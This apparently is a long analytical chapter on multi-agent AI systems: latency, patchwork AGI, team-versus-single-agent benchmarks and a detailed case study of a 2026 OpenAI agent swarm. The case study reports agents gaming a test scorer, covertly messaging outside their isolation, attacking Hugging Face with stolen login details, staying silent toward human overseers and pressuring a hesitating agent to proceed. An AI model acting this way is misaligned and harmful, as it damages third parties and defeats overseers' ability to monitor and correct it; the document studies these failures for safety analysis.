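Distance also limits how fast copies can communicate. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. A signal between New York and California, about 4,000 km apart, takes 20 milliseconds, the time an instance needs to write one token at 50 tokens a second. A signal to the far side of the Earth takes 100 milliseconds, or the time to write five tokens. Real networks are somewhat slower because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. These delays would matter little to agents that exchange messages hundreds of tokens long, which take seconds to write.

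The same delay within a single instance would slow it drastically. Llama 3 70B passes each token through its 80 layers one after another. If every layer had to wait for a 40-millisecond round trip between New York and California, one token would take at least 3.2 seconds instead of 0.02. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep the chips that work together on one token close to each other, even though they can move a whole conversation between the coasts.

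*An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* goes further, arguing that delay will turn the parts of a system into separate individuals, because signals take time to cross the system and its parts therefore have different information at any given moment. But the same is true of the regions of a human brain. Delay becomes important when a part has to make decisions before signals from the rest can reach it.

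On Earth, communication delays would seldom divide copies of an AI that works at today's speeds. Copies on every continent could run on the same weights, pursue a common goal and learn of an important event within a fraction of a second. No human organisation has ever been so closely coordinated, although each copy would still not share most of its thoughts. But if an AI thought a thousand times faster, each copy could write 5,000 tokens in the time a message took to cross the planet.

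Distance has the same effect even at ordinary speeds. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, long enough for an instance there to write 9,000 to 66,000 tokens. It would have to handle any emergency by itself, using its training and old news, as a colonial governor did in the age of sail.

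## Experiments comparing one AI agent with many

Even if a group of agents counts as many minds, its members might be able to do together what none of them can do alone. Nobody in a hospital can do every job there, yet the hospital can treat almost anyone. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear this way, in a network of agents none of which is an AGI. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

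Their example is a report on a company's finances. A coordinator asks one agent to find market news and company filings. Another agent extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and a third, which can run code, looks for trends. The coordinator then writes the report. If none of the four could have produced it alone, the network has an ability that its members lack. A patchwork AGI would be a network that had such abilities across most kinds of intellectual work.

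### Why a network might get there first

The hypothesis rests on division of labour and cost. Agents that divide the work could get round the limits of any one agent's tools, training data or capacity to take in text. The strongest models are too expensive for most jobs, so a business that wants its invoices sorted will buy a cheaper model that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce many specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to the right one.

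Cost explains why such a network would exist, but only division of labour could make the network more capable than the best single model, and that advantage shrinks as single models improve. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By spring 2026, METR, which makes these measurements, put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

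Tomašev and colleagues also consider a single system a possible route to AGI, and their proposals concern future networks, not today's. A patchwork of agents would form slowly if businesses found agents expensive to put to work. People might also supply skills that the agents lack. That comes close to making the hypothesis trivial, because a network with enough people in it can already do everything people can do. The researchers would still count a mixed network as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and gave people only narrow jobs.

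There might be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a better coordinator for existing agents.

RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* makes the stronger claim that a distributed superintelligence is already here, because models and agents together can do things no single model can. By that standard, human society has always been a superintelligence, since no one person can make a car or run a city. A more useful question is whether several agents can beat one agent with the same resources.

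*Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that specialist models can learn from far less data than a single model that covers every task. It assumes that real tasks fall into separate groups, and that the tasks within a group vary in only d ways, while a model covering all the groups faces D kinds of variation. With N training examples, a specialist's error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), and the single model's in proportion to N^(−1/D). If d is 5 and D is 20, a specialist needs 2⁵ = 32 times as much data to halve its error, while the single model needs 2²⁰, or about a million times as much.

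This gap depends on two assumptions that favor the network. The single model has to learn without knowing how the tasks are grouped, while the network has a router that sends every task to the right specialist. A large model that learns during training to tell tax questions from poetry would already have much of the specialists' advantage. So the argument shows why structure helps a learner, but not that the structure has to consist of separate agents.

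### Teams against single agents

A team of five agents can easily use five times as much computing as one agent, so a win for the team may show only that more computing helps. A fairer test gives the single agent as much computing as the team. Another useful test compares the team's result with the best result from five agents working separately. If the team can't beat that, its members have gained nothing from talking to each other.

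Without these controls, teams usually score higher than single agents. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team, according to Anthropic figures compiled by R&D World (2026). The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 goes from 84.3% to 88.5%, so a team of Opus 4.8 agents does about as well as a single Mythos 5 agent.

*AutoSwarm* (2026) reports similar gains on long programming tasks, of 10 to 15 percentage points for teams built on each of three models. With one of those models, MiniMax-M3, the team completed many more of the requested changes, but it also altered protected files more often and broke slightly more existing functions.

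In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams scored higher than single agents but used their tools 44 to 140 times per task, compared with about 20 times for a single agent. Teams on a "blocking" schedule, in which the coordinator waits for its workers, took more than three times as long as a single agent. The gains were largest on easy tasks, which counts somewhat against the patchwork hypothesis, because that hypothesis depends on teams succeeding where single agents fail.

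The results at equal cost are mixed. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) tested agents on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. An automatic process improved the instructions for one agent or for a team, which raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points for the single agent and 11.2 for the team. That difference is two tasks, which chance could easily produce. Even when the researchers allowed the team two to three times as much computing, it only tied with the single agent. In *SwarmBench* (2026), however, a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent kept revising its work until it had spent as much as a team coordinated by the same model, and the team still did better on three of four tasks.

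Training explains part of the disagreement. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), an ordinary model scored 59.0% on BrowseComp when working alone and 58.0% when it could delegate to other agents. A version trained for teamwork scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% when it could delegate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown similarly said that earlier attempts at teamwork failed because reasoning models had learned to reason alone and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them. Negative results from models without this training may therefore soon be out of date.

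The software around the agents also affects their results. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes three two-hour attempts to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. A single agent got it down to 1,333 cycles for $39.20. A coordinator with twenty cheaper workers reached 1,366 cycles for $82.12. With more efficient software for the workers, a team of the same size reached 1,127 cycles for $60.11. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so luck may account for some of the difference.

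### Whether the agents gain from talking

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) separates the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of extra attempts. Agents wrote a program to classify the points in a network. One agent working for 12 hours scored 52.7 on average, and a team of two working for 6 hours scored 57.4, using the same 12 agent-hours. But the better of two agents working separately for 6 hours each scored 57.6. So the team beat the single agent mainly because it had a second attempt, and communication between the agents had no measurable benefit.

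Extra time was worth very little here. The single agents had already reached 52.0 after 6 hours, so another 6 hours brought them only 0.7 points. An agent that starts with a poor idea may spend the rest of the day improving it, while a second agent may start with a better one. (The researchers took the 6-hour scores from the 12-hour runs, and an agent that knew it had only 6 hours might have paced itself differently.)

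*Avalon-M1* (2026) covers a wider range of work, with 784 runs on 49 open-ended research and engineering problems. A model worked for up to 12 hours, either alone or with other agents it "hired". Teams of the best size overtook the single agent after about 25 minutes, but the final differences were small. Teams with eight hires finished slightly below the single agent.

A physics experiment provides better evidence for teamwork. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), agents searched for mathematical models of an exotic state of matter. A swarm did better than isolated agents with the same instructions, tools and quota. It searched more widely, and its agents combined partial findings and built on each other's results. A swarm of seven agents took 5.5 hours to reach a score of 5 on the paper's main measure, and a swarm of twenty took 2.5 hours.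 However, another run with twenty agents never reached 5, so one successful run is weak evidence of how a swarm of that size will usually perform.

The result closest to the patchwork hypothesis comes from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Understanding AI, their 17 September 2026 paper compared several kinds of teams of agents with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. The teams still scored higher on certain benchmarks and finished one task that the single agent never completed. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

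That helps explain several of the other results. If an agent can check that a partial result is correct, the rest of the team can build on it safely; otherwise, they may build on a mistake. One task that only a team can finish shows that the basic effect is possible, but a patchwork AGI would need a far broader range of abilities.

*Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Lin, describes a much larger project at the coding company Cursor, in which a long-running swarm of agents built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. Because this is a vendor's account of its own project and includes no single-agent comparison, it is better evidence of how much a swarm can attempt than of the benefit of using many agents instead of one.

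### How a team handles mistakes

The way a team of agents is organised affects how information and errors spread through it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, distinguishes four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate. A centralised team has a coordinator that also monitors progress. In a decentralised team, the agents debate and steer the work together. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets its workers talk directly to each other.

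The researchers define an error amplification factor as the team's error rate divided by a single agent's, so a factor above 1 means the team makes errors more often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes their results as 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones.

An invented example shows how errors can multiply like this. Suppose twenty agents each do one part of a job and get it wrong 2% of the time, and a single wrong part ruins the whole job. The job then fails with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, which is about 17 times the failure rate of one agent on one part. If a coordinator catches three-quarters of the mistakes, the job's failure rate falls to about 10%, or about 5 times that of one agent on one part. A coordinator that reads everyone's work can therefore be worth adding even if it does none of the work itself.

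A team can be wrong 17.2 times as often as a single agent only on tasks that the single agent gets wrong less than 6% of the time, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The factor therefore can't apply to every task. The Google and MIT researchers also define a separate factor for the extra work that poor coordination causes, which has no such limit. For either kind of factor, the lesson for team design is that a larger team has more ways to fail when no one checks the parts.

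### From ten agents to a thousand

Anthropic tested larger teams of agents for Claude Opus 5.5's system card, which reports the model's abilities and risks. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and that gains beyond ten were much smaller. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time.

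On that evidence, the extra agents increased speed more than ability. The philosopher Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, describes the trade-off with λ (lambda), the "stepping on toes" parameter that economists use for human teams. If N agents share a job, they finish it N^λ times as fast as one agent would. A hundred agents are therefore a hundred times as fast as one when λ is 1, and no faster when λ is 0.

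A swarm of N agents takes 1/N^λ as long as one agent, so it uses N^(1−λ) times as much computing in total. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to its value for groups of people.

| Agents | Speed compared with one agent | Total computing compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
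| 1,000 | 32 to 126 times | 8 to 32 times |
| 10,000 | 100 to 631 times | 16 to 100 times |

A thousand agents could therefore do in a day what would take one agent one to four months, at 8 to 32 times the price. Whether the speed is worth the extra money depends on the deadline. A company trying to find a security flaw before criminals do might pay it, but a student with a month to finish an essay would be wasting money.

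The bottom rows of the table are the least reliable, because λ may not stay the same as a team grows. Some steps have to wait for others, and if 1% of a job has to be done in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than 100 times as fast as one agent, whatever λ was for the first ten. But λ could also rise as developers get better at training agents to work together.

λ also applies only to jobs that one agent could finish eventually. If a job is beyond a single agent however long it works, as one task in the Microsoft and Berkeley tests seems to have been, there is no single-agent time to compare with.

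### Steep diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents helps much less with solving hard problems than with working faster. How much it helps depends on how quickly returns diminish. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the number of agents to the power 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse.

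Some predictions that AI will rapidly improve itself rely on huge numbers of AI researchers working in parallel, so they depend heavily on how much adding researchers speeds up research. Naam points out that in an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the effective research labour makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast. After ten doublings, which turn one researcher into about a thousand, research would be about 1,000 times as fast on Eth and Davidson's assumption, about 14,000 times as fast on Chan and colleagues' assumption, and only 32 to 128 times as fast using Ord's λ.

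In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam had already estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He admits that there is less data on large teams than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change his conclusion.

Another problem is that test scores are a flawed measure of diminishing returns, because they can't go above 100%. When Mythos 5 went from 88.0% to 93.3% on BrowseComp, it gained only 5.3 points but eliminated 44% of its failures. Some of the flattening Naam describes may come from tests that have become too easy. Still, a ceiling can't explain why Anthropic's smaller teams caught up with 100 agents, unless they were all close to the top score.

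### The Navier–Stokes swarm

The most famous achievement of an agent swarm is in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, using about 10,000 agents at once over 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to prove either that a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or that it can break down.

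The run used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. Ord's estimate of λ implies that a single agent would have needed between one and six years, because so much of a large swarm's effort goes into duplicated work and coordination. This assumes a single agent could have solved the problem at all.

On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Brown put the result down to a very powerful model and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as the swarm, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are so expensive. On Ord's figures, 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 to 18 days.

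His view deserves some weight, because he researches multi-agent systems and would have had reason to exaggerate their importance. But OpenAI also has an interest in advertising how powerful its models are, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. A run of the same model with one agent, or with a hundred that never communicate, is missing. Without that comparison, the Navier–Stokes result is weak evidence for patchwork AGI, even though it involved more agents than any of the controlled tests.

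The result is not yet an official solution either. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its $1 million prize for solving the problem require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before late 2028.

### Whether copies think alike

A swarm whose agents all run on the same weights is especially at risk of duplicating work. A thousand agents with the same idea may find out little more than one would.

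Statistics gives a way to put a number on this. Suppose N agents each estimate something, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging all N estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to about 5 independent ones, a hundred to about 9, and a thousand to just under 10. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join. So even a modest tendency to make the same mistakes would produce something like the pattern in the Opus 5.5 tests, with a large gain from the first ten agents and small gains afterwards. The tests don't establish that shared mistakes were the cause, since agents may also have got in each other's way or run out of useful work.

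The formula applies when a group averages its answers, and shared errors harm a majority vote in much the same way. They do less harm when someone can easily recognise a good answer. If a program can verify proofs, for example, one correct proof from 1,000 agents is enough, even if the other 999 failed in the same way. For that kind of problem, the variety of the agents' attempts matters most.

Copies of an agent can get different results on the same task because the model chooses its words partly at random, and an early choice can change the rest of the attempt. In the network-classification test, the scores of separate agents working on the same task had a standard deviation of 10.5 points, which is why a second attempt helped so much.

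There is little sign here that communication reduced this variety by making the agents more alike. The teams of two did have a smaller spread, at 8.1 points, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the better of two separate results would alone reduce the spread to about 8.7. The paper's projections for larger budgets are slightly higher for separate agents than for pairs, at 71.6 against 69.8, though according to the paper this is the least certain part of the comparison.

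Comparing attempts can't reveal what all of them missed. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by Felin and Holweg about an AI trained on everything people had written about flying machines by the late nineteenth century. Most experts thought powered flight was impossible, so the AI would probably have agreed. A thousand copies of it might all have predicted that the Wright brothers would fail, each for a different reason.

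Singer and Garzino Demo think the remedy is a group of AIs that reason differently. They draw on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a varied group can be expected to beat a group of the best individual problem-solvers on hard enough problems. When one member gets stuck, another with a different method can often take the solution further. A group can also include both cautious members who keep its conclusions reliable and speculative ones who try unlikely ideas, while one thinker would find it hard to do both.

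Variety also stops a group from settling on an answer too soon. For decades most doctors thought stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, partly because an influential mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. If many copies of one AI agent shared a message board, a persuasive early post could likewise lead them to dismiss the right answer, and there might be no stubborn minority to resist it.

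The argument is plausible, but most of its evidence comes from science done by humans and from simplified mathematical models. Singer and Garzino Demo say that nothing in these mechanisms depends on being human. They may be right, but variety helps only if the team is good enough at the task. One strong model can beat a varied group of weak ones, and Brown's account of the Navier–Stokes result is consistent with this.

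Developers can get some variety from a single model by keeping its copies apart for a while. The swarm in *SoL-Pi* used separate message boards for small groups, and a coordinator passed findings between them, so a bad idea in one group didn't necessarily reach the others at once. But separation can't remove a blind spot in the weights, because every group has the same one. Removing it requires models with different weights, and even those may share mistakes if they were trained on much of the same text.

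## The Hugging Face incident as a case of copies acting together

In the experiments on teams, researchers chose in advance which agents would work together. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI formed a swarm that nobody had planned. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, giving each its own task and intending to keep them isolated. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and within a week the swarm had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents in the swarm joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

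Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

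The agents shared the same weights, and hundreds of them were also stuck in the same way at the same time. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, and its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents tried to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

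### How quickly the agents converged

The main message board began late on 8 July with a single request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a cheat that worked for every task in the test.

Agents that found the board seemed to understand it at once. The first request was a short string of codes and abbreviations that an outsider could hardly have followed, yet other agents replied to it. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed to give too little context. They suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already share much of the context that a message leaves out.

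The agents also changed direction together. On 11 July, after one agent had posted a method that worked against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. (Some of these agents may have helped only briefly before they went back to something else.)

Agents can converge because they talk to each other or because they think alike, and the board's mailboxes are an example of both. On 9 July, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. After that, agents noticed each other's mailboxes and copied them. The repeated invention is good evidence that the copies thought alike, but it is also evidence against a single mind,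 which would not have needed to invent the mailbox twice.

The agents also shared a mistake. They concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the cheat from the first night would have earned full marks. The swarm spent the following days trying to get past a check that did not exist. The shared weights don't fully explain this, since the paper does describe such a check and agents passed the belief on to newcomers. But hundreds of agents worked on the problem for days without correcting the error.

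None of the agents told a person what was going on. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some of these wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they saw no way to do it. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. So either the chance for each agent was far below 1%, or the agents' choices were closely linked. Both explanations fit a group of copies with the same trained habits, and both give developers less reason to expect that some agent in a large enough swarm will report the others.

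### A coordinator that nobody appointed

The agent that started the board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task found the board and introduced itself as PHASEONE[big]. (The investigators wrote "[big]" in place of the second half of the name, which OpenAI withheld.) The second agent had a much larger computing budget, and the first sent over its notes and let it take over the research. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the second agent the "new boss" of a sprawling hierarchy.

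PHASEONE[big] did behave like a manager. It wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate and not try to own everything, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. It put some agents in charge of whole lines of research, and they passed parts of it on to others. It also made some long-running agents "recruiters", which looked for volunteers for risky experiments.

PHASEONE[big] seems to have had a smaller role than "boss" implies. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. That share, 30%, is larger than 10% because agents passed their assignments on. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 17% and 48%.

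Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411, which had made one of the main breakthroughs, became an important coordinator, as did LILY. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments related to the attack, in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to break into. It seems to have stopped pursuing this when the agents it had assigned found no connection. If one mind controlled the swarm, its main coordinator would not normally drop out of the largest project while hundreds of other agents carried on.

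PHASEONE[big] is still an example of a dominant instance, at least for part of the swarm and for a few days. It probably owed its position more to circumstances than to ability, since nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the same weights. It arrived early, inherited another agent's notes, and had the budget to keep working after others had to stop. If circumstances did matter more, a developer can't predict from the weights which copy will end up directing the others.

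The coordinators could not keep themselves running. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the eleven that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process ended the agents' runs, though they don't know which. Activity on the board then fell sharply, but so many other agents had stopped too that the drop doesn't show the swarm depended on its coordinators.

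### Why agents took risks for one another

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
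| To obtain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| To get its target program reset | 25 |
| To help its peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. Taken at face value, they suggest that most agents joined because they expected to gain something for their own task, as strangers in a crowd might, and that only a quarter were following an assignment or an agreed division of labour.

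The rest of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. They posted discoveries that had no clear use for their own tasks, and several handed over their notes as their runs ended. One agent wrote that it might be unfair to keep a finding to itself, because others had tasks and deadlines too. Explicit trades were rare. The investigators also looked for free-riders, meaning agents that worked only on their own problem and left the general research to others. They noticed none, although agents tended to prefer work that would help with their own tasks.

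Some agents went further and risked their own tasks for what they called the "collective". An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never see what the scorer does next, but it could use the board to arrange for other agents to find out. This is one of the clearest examples of something the swarm could do that a lone agent couldn't, however long it ran. Such an experiment could easily go wrong and make the agent fail its task.

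Other experiments were riskier. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its own run, promised to report back, and was never heard from again. The others waited about ten minutes, then posted a warning not to repeat the test. In another case, an agent with authority over an experiment told the volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term for a character's permanent death. Here it meant that the volunteer would almost certainly fail its task. The weights would survive in every other copy, so if AIs are counted by their weights, losing the volunteer's run would not count as the death of an AI.

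Many of the agents making these sacrifices also had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. An agent might put its own chance of passing at 2% and think its experiment would raise the chances of each of 500 others by 0.1 percentage points. By volunteering, it would give up 0.02 expected passes and gain 0.5 for the group, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at least 4% as much as its own. The sacrifices therefore show that the agents gave some weight to one another's success, but not that they cared about it as much as their own.

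A few agents with more to lose hesitated. An agent called EARLY[big], which still had a very large budget, wrote that ending its run would help the team but give up its own chance. Others urged it on, and it eventually agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero. Another, KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent told it that the result would save hundreds and asked it to keep its word. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against taking part but that fairness was in favour, and it appears to have gone ahead.

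The agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it estimated that the danger to its task outweighed the small benefit. By then other agents had already tried the idea.

If the copies had fully shared one goal, they would not have needed to pressure each other. They would have disagreed only about whether an experiment was likely to work. Instead they appealed to promises and fairness, as people do when they want someone to make a sacrifice for the group.

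### Training as a cause of the cooperation

The agents may have helped one another because OpenAI had taught them to. OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication began when agents carried habits from team training into tasks they were supposed to do alone. Its monitoring showed that severe cases became more common during one training run that contributed to the internal model.

Agents also tended to adopt goals from other agents' messages. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents can be led into doing things nobody intended when they don't consistently distrust each other's goals. Agents that habitually obey each other's messages look united, whether or not they want the same thing.

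Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was less surprised than most by the collaboration. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that he sees it as a trend in the industry. His company's site has spaces where people can add their agents to a joint project, and the agents coordinate through a shared message board. The swarm worked in a familiar way, but it was unusual because it had no permission and because OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it. The weights never left OpenAI's computers, so the company could have stopped every copy, but for days it didn't know it needed to.

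### Where the swarm came apart

PHASEONE[big] complained early on of "too many duplicate efforts". To reduce the confusion, agents developed rules for sharing equipment. A file or a project could have an "owner". An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a proposal.

Sometimes the rules worked well. In one team, only agent B was allowed to change a shared file. The file vanished and B stopped answering. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

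At other times the rules didn't help. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None replied in time, so it went ahead. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and couldn't tell whether this was careless or hostile. OpenAI quotes a complaint that a group of agents had blocked a queue and ignored requests to pause, and concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

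Much of this confusion arose because the agents had no shared memory. By the evening of 9 July, the board's list of top-level entries had reached 14 megabytes, or about 3.5 million tokens at roughly four characters per token. Most of it was fragments of files, and no agent could keep up with it all. Even the agent that founded the board wrote that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, apparently without realising that they had followed its example.

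A single agent could also lose its memory. The virtual computers that the agents worked on occasionally reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent experience but not its messages on the board. One agent found messages there that it had evidently written but didn't remember sending. Anyone who counts minds by memory would have to decide whether an agent was still the same mind after a reset.

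The agents also had trouble verifying each other's identity. Anyone could post under any name, and copies of one model may write so much alike that style does little to distinguish them. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Within an hour, agents had begun to sign important messages cryptographically. Each signer published a key that others could use to check that a later message came from the same source. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

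Signatures are strong evidence that the agents were separate, because they are only useful to someone who can be deceived about who is speaking. They are also evidence that the group could repair its own faults. Agents that rediscovered the board after 13 July also began using signatures, although most of the swarm's earlier members had stopped running by then.

Agents with the same weights did not always make the same moral judgements either. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another kept using stolen login details but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it saw serious ethical risks. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A fellow agent, which was probably taking part in the attack itself, vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into granting access), and the third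 agent obeyed.

These cases are memorable but rare. Far more often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One explained that its task was impossible and that its peers were already doing it. The refusal shows that a copy could decide differently from the rest, but the participation rate of over 90% suggests that copies seldom did.

### What the investigators could see

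The transcripts are a good record of the swarm but not of OpenAI's agents in general. OpenAI selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the message board, so the tens of thousands that never found it are missing. Within the swarm, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and found a likely author for nearly all the others. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose the period and could remove confidential details from the published report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note.

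A bigger problem is that people read only a small part of this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though instances of that model had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, with errors that the investigators took some time to notice. They also found it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were, and they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

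This bias would exaggerate the signs of unity more than the signs of plurality. The most reliable evidence is therefore the evidence that depends least on interpretation, such as the number of messages, when agents joined, and the existence of signatures. Claims about why an agent volunteered are less certain. Even a perfect reading of its written reasoning might not reveal what caused it to act.

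It is also unclear how much the cooperation achieved. OpenAI writes that the agents, by pooling their work, did much more than any one of them might have done alone. Wijk and colleagues agree that the swarm reached some milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have, but say it never found a general way past the scorer during the period they studied. They couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

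The incident doesn't show whether the agents cooperated because they shared weights or because they shared circumstances, since nearly all the agents in the attack shared both. The small minority running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked alongside the others, which suggests that identical weights weren't necessary. But both models came from the same company and may have had similar training. A better test would be to give the same impossible tasks to 1,200 agents from many developers and see whether they cooperated as readily.

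### A hive, a program or a crowd

Krueger told CBS News that the agents were like a bee colony, where everything the bees do serves the survival and reproduction of the hive. That fits the agents that gave up their own runs, but it fits the bargaining badly. Most worker bees never reproduce, so a worker has little to gain apart from the hive. Each agent had its own task and score, and many considered that score when deciding whether to help. Krueger also compared the agents to prison inmates who can cooperate once someone has taken off their handcuffs. Judging by the transcripts, this is the better comparison, because inmates are many minds with a common interest.

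Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, also thinks the number 1,200 is misleading, but for the opposite reason. He told Yascha Mounk that the agents were one program "multitasked into a thousand elements", and that OpenAI could have run the same tasks one after another. In his view, the test environment failed, and talk of agents breaking out and conspiring distracts from OpenAI's negligence. He objects to any language that attributes intentions to the agents.

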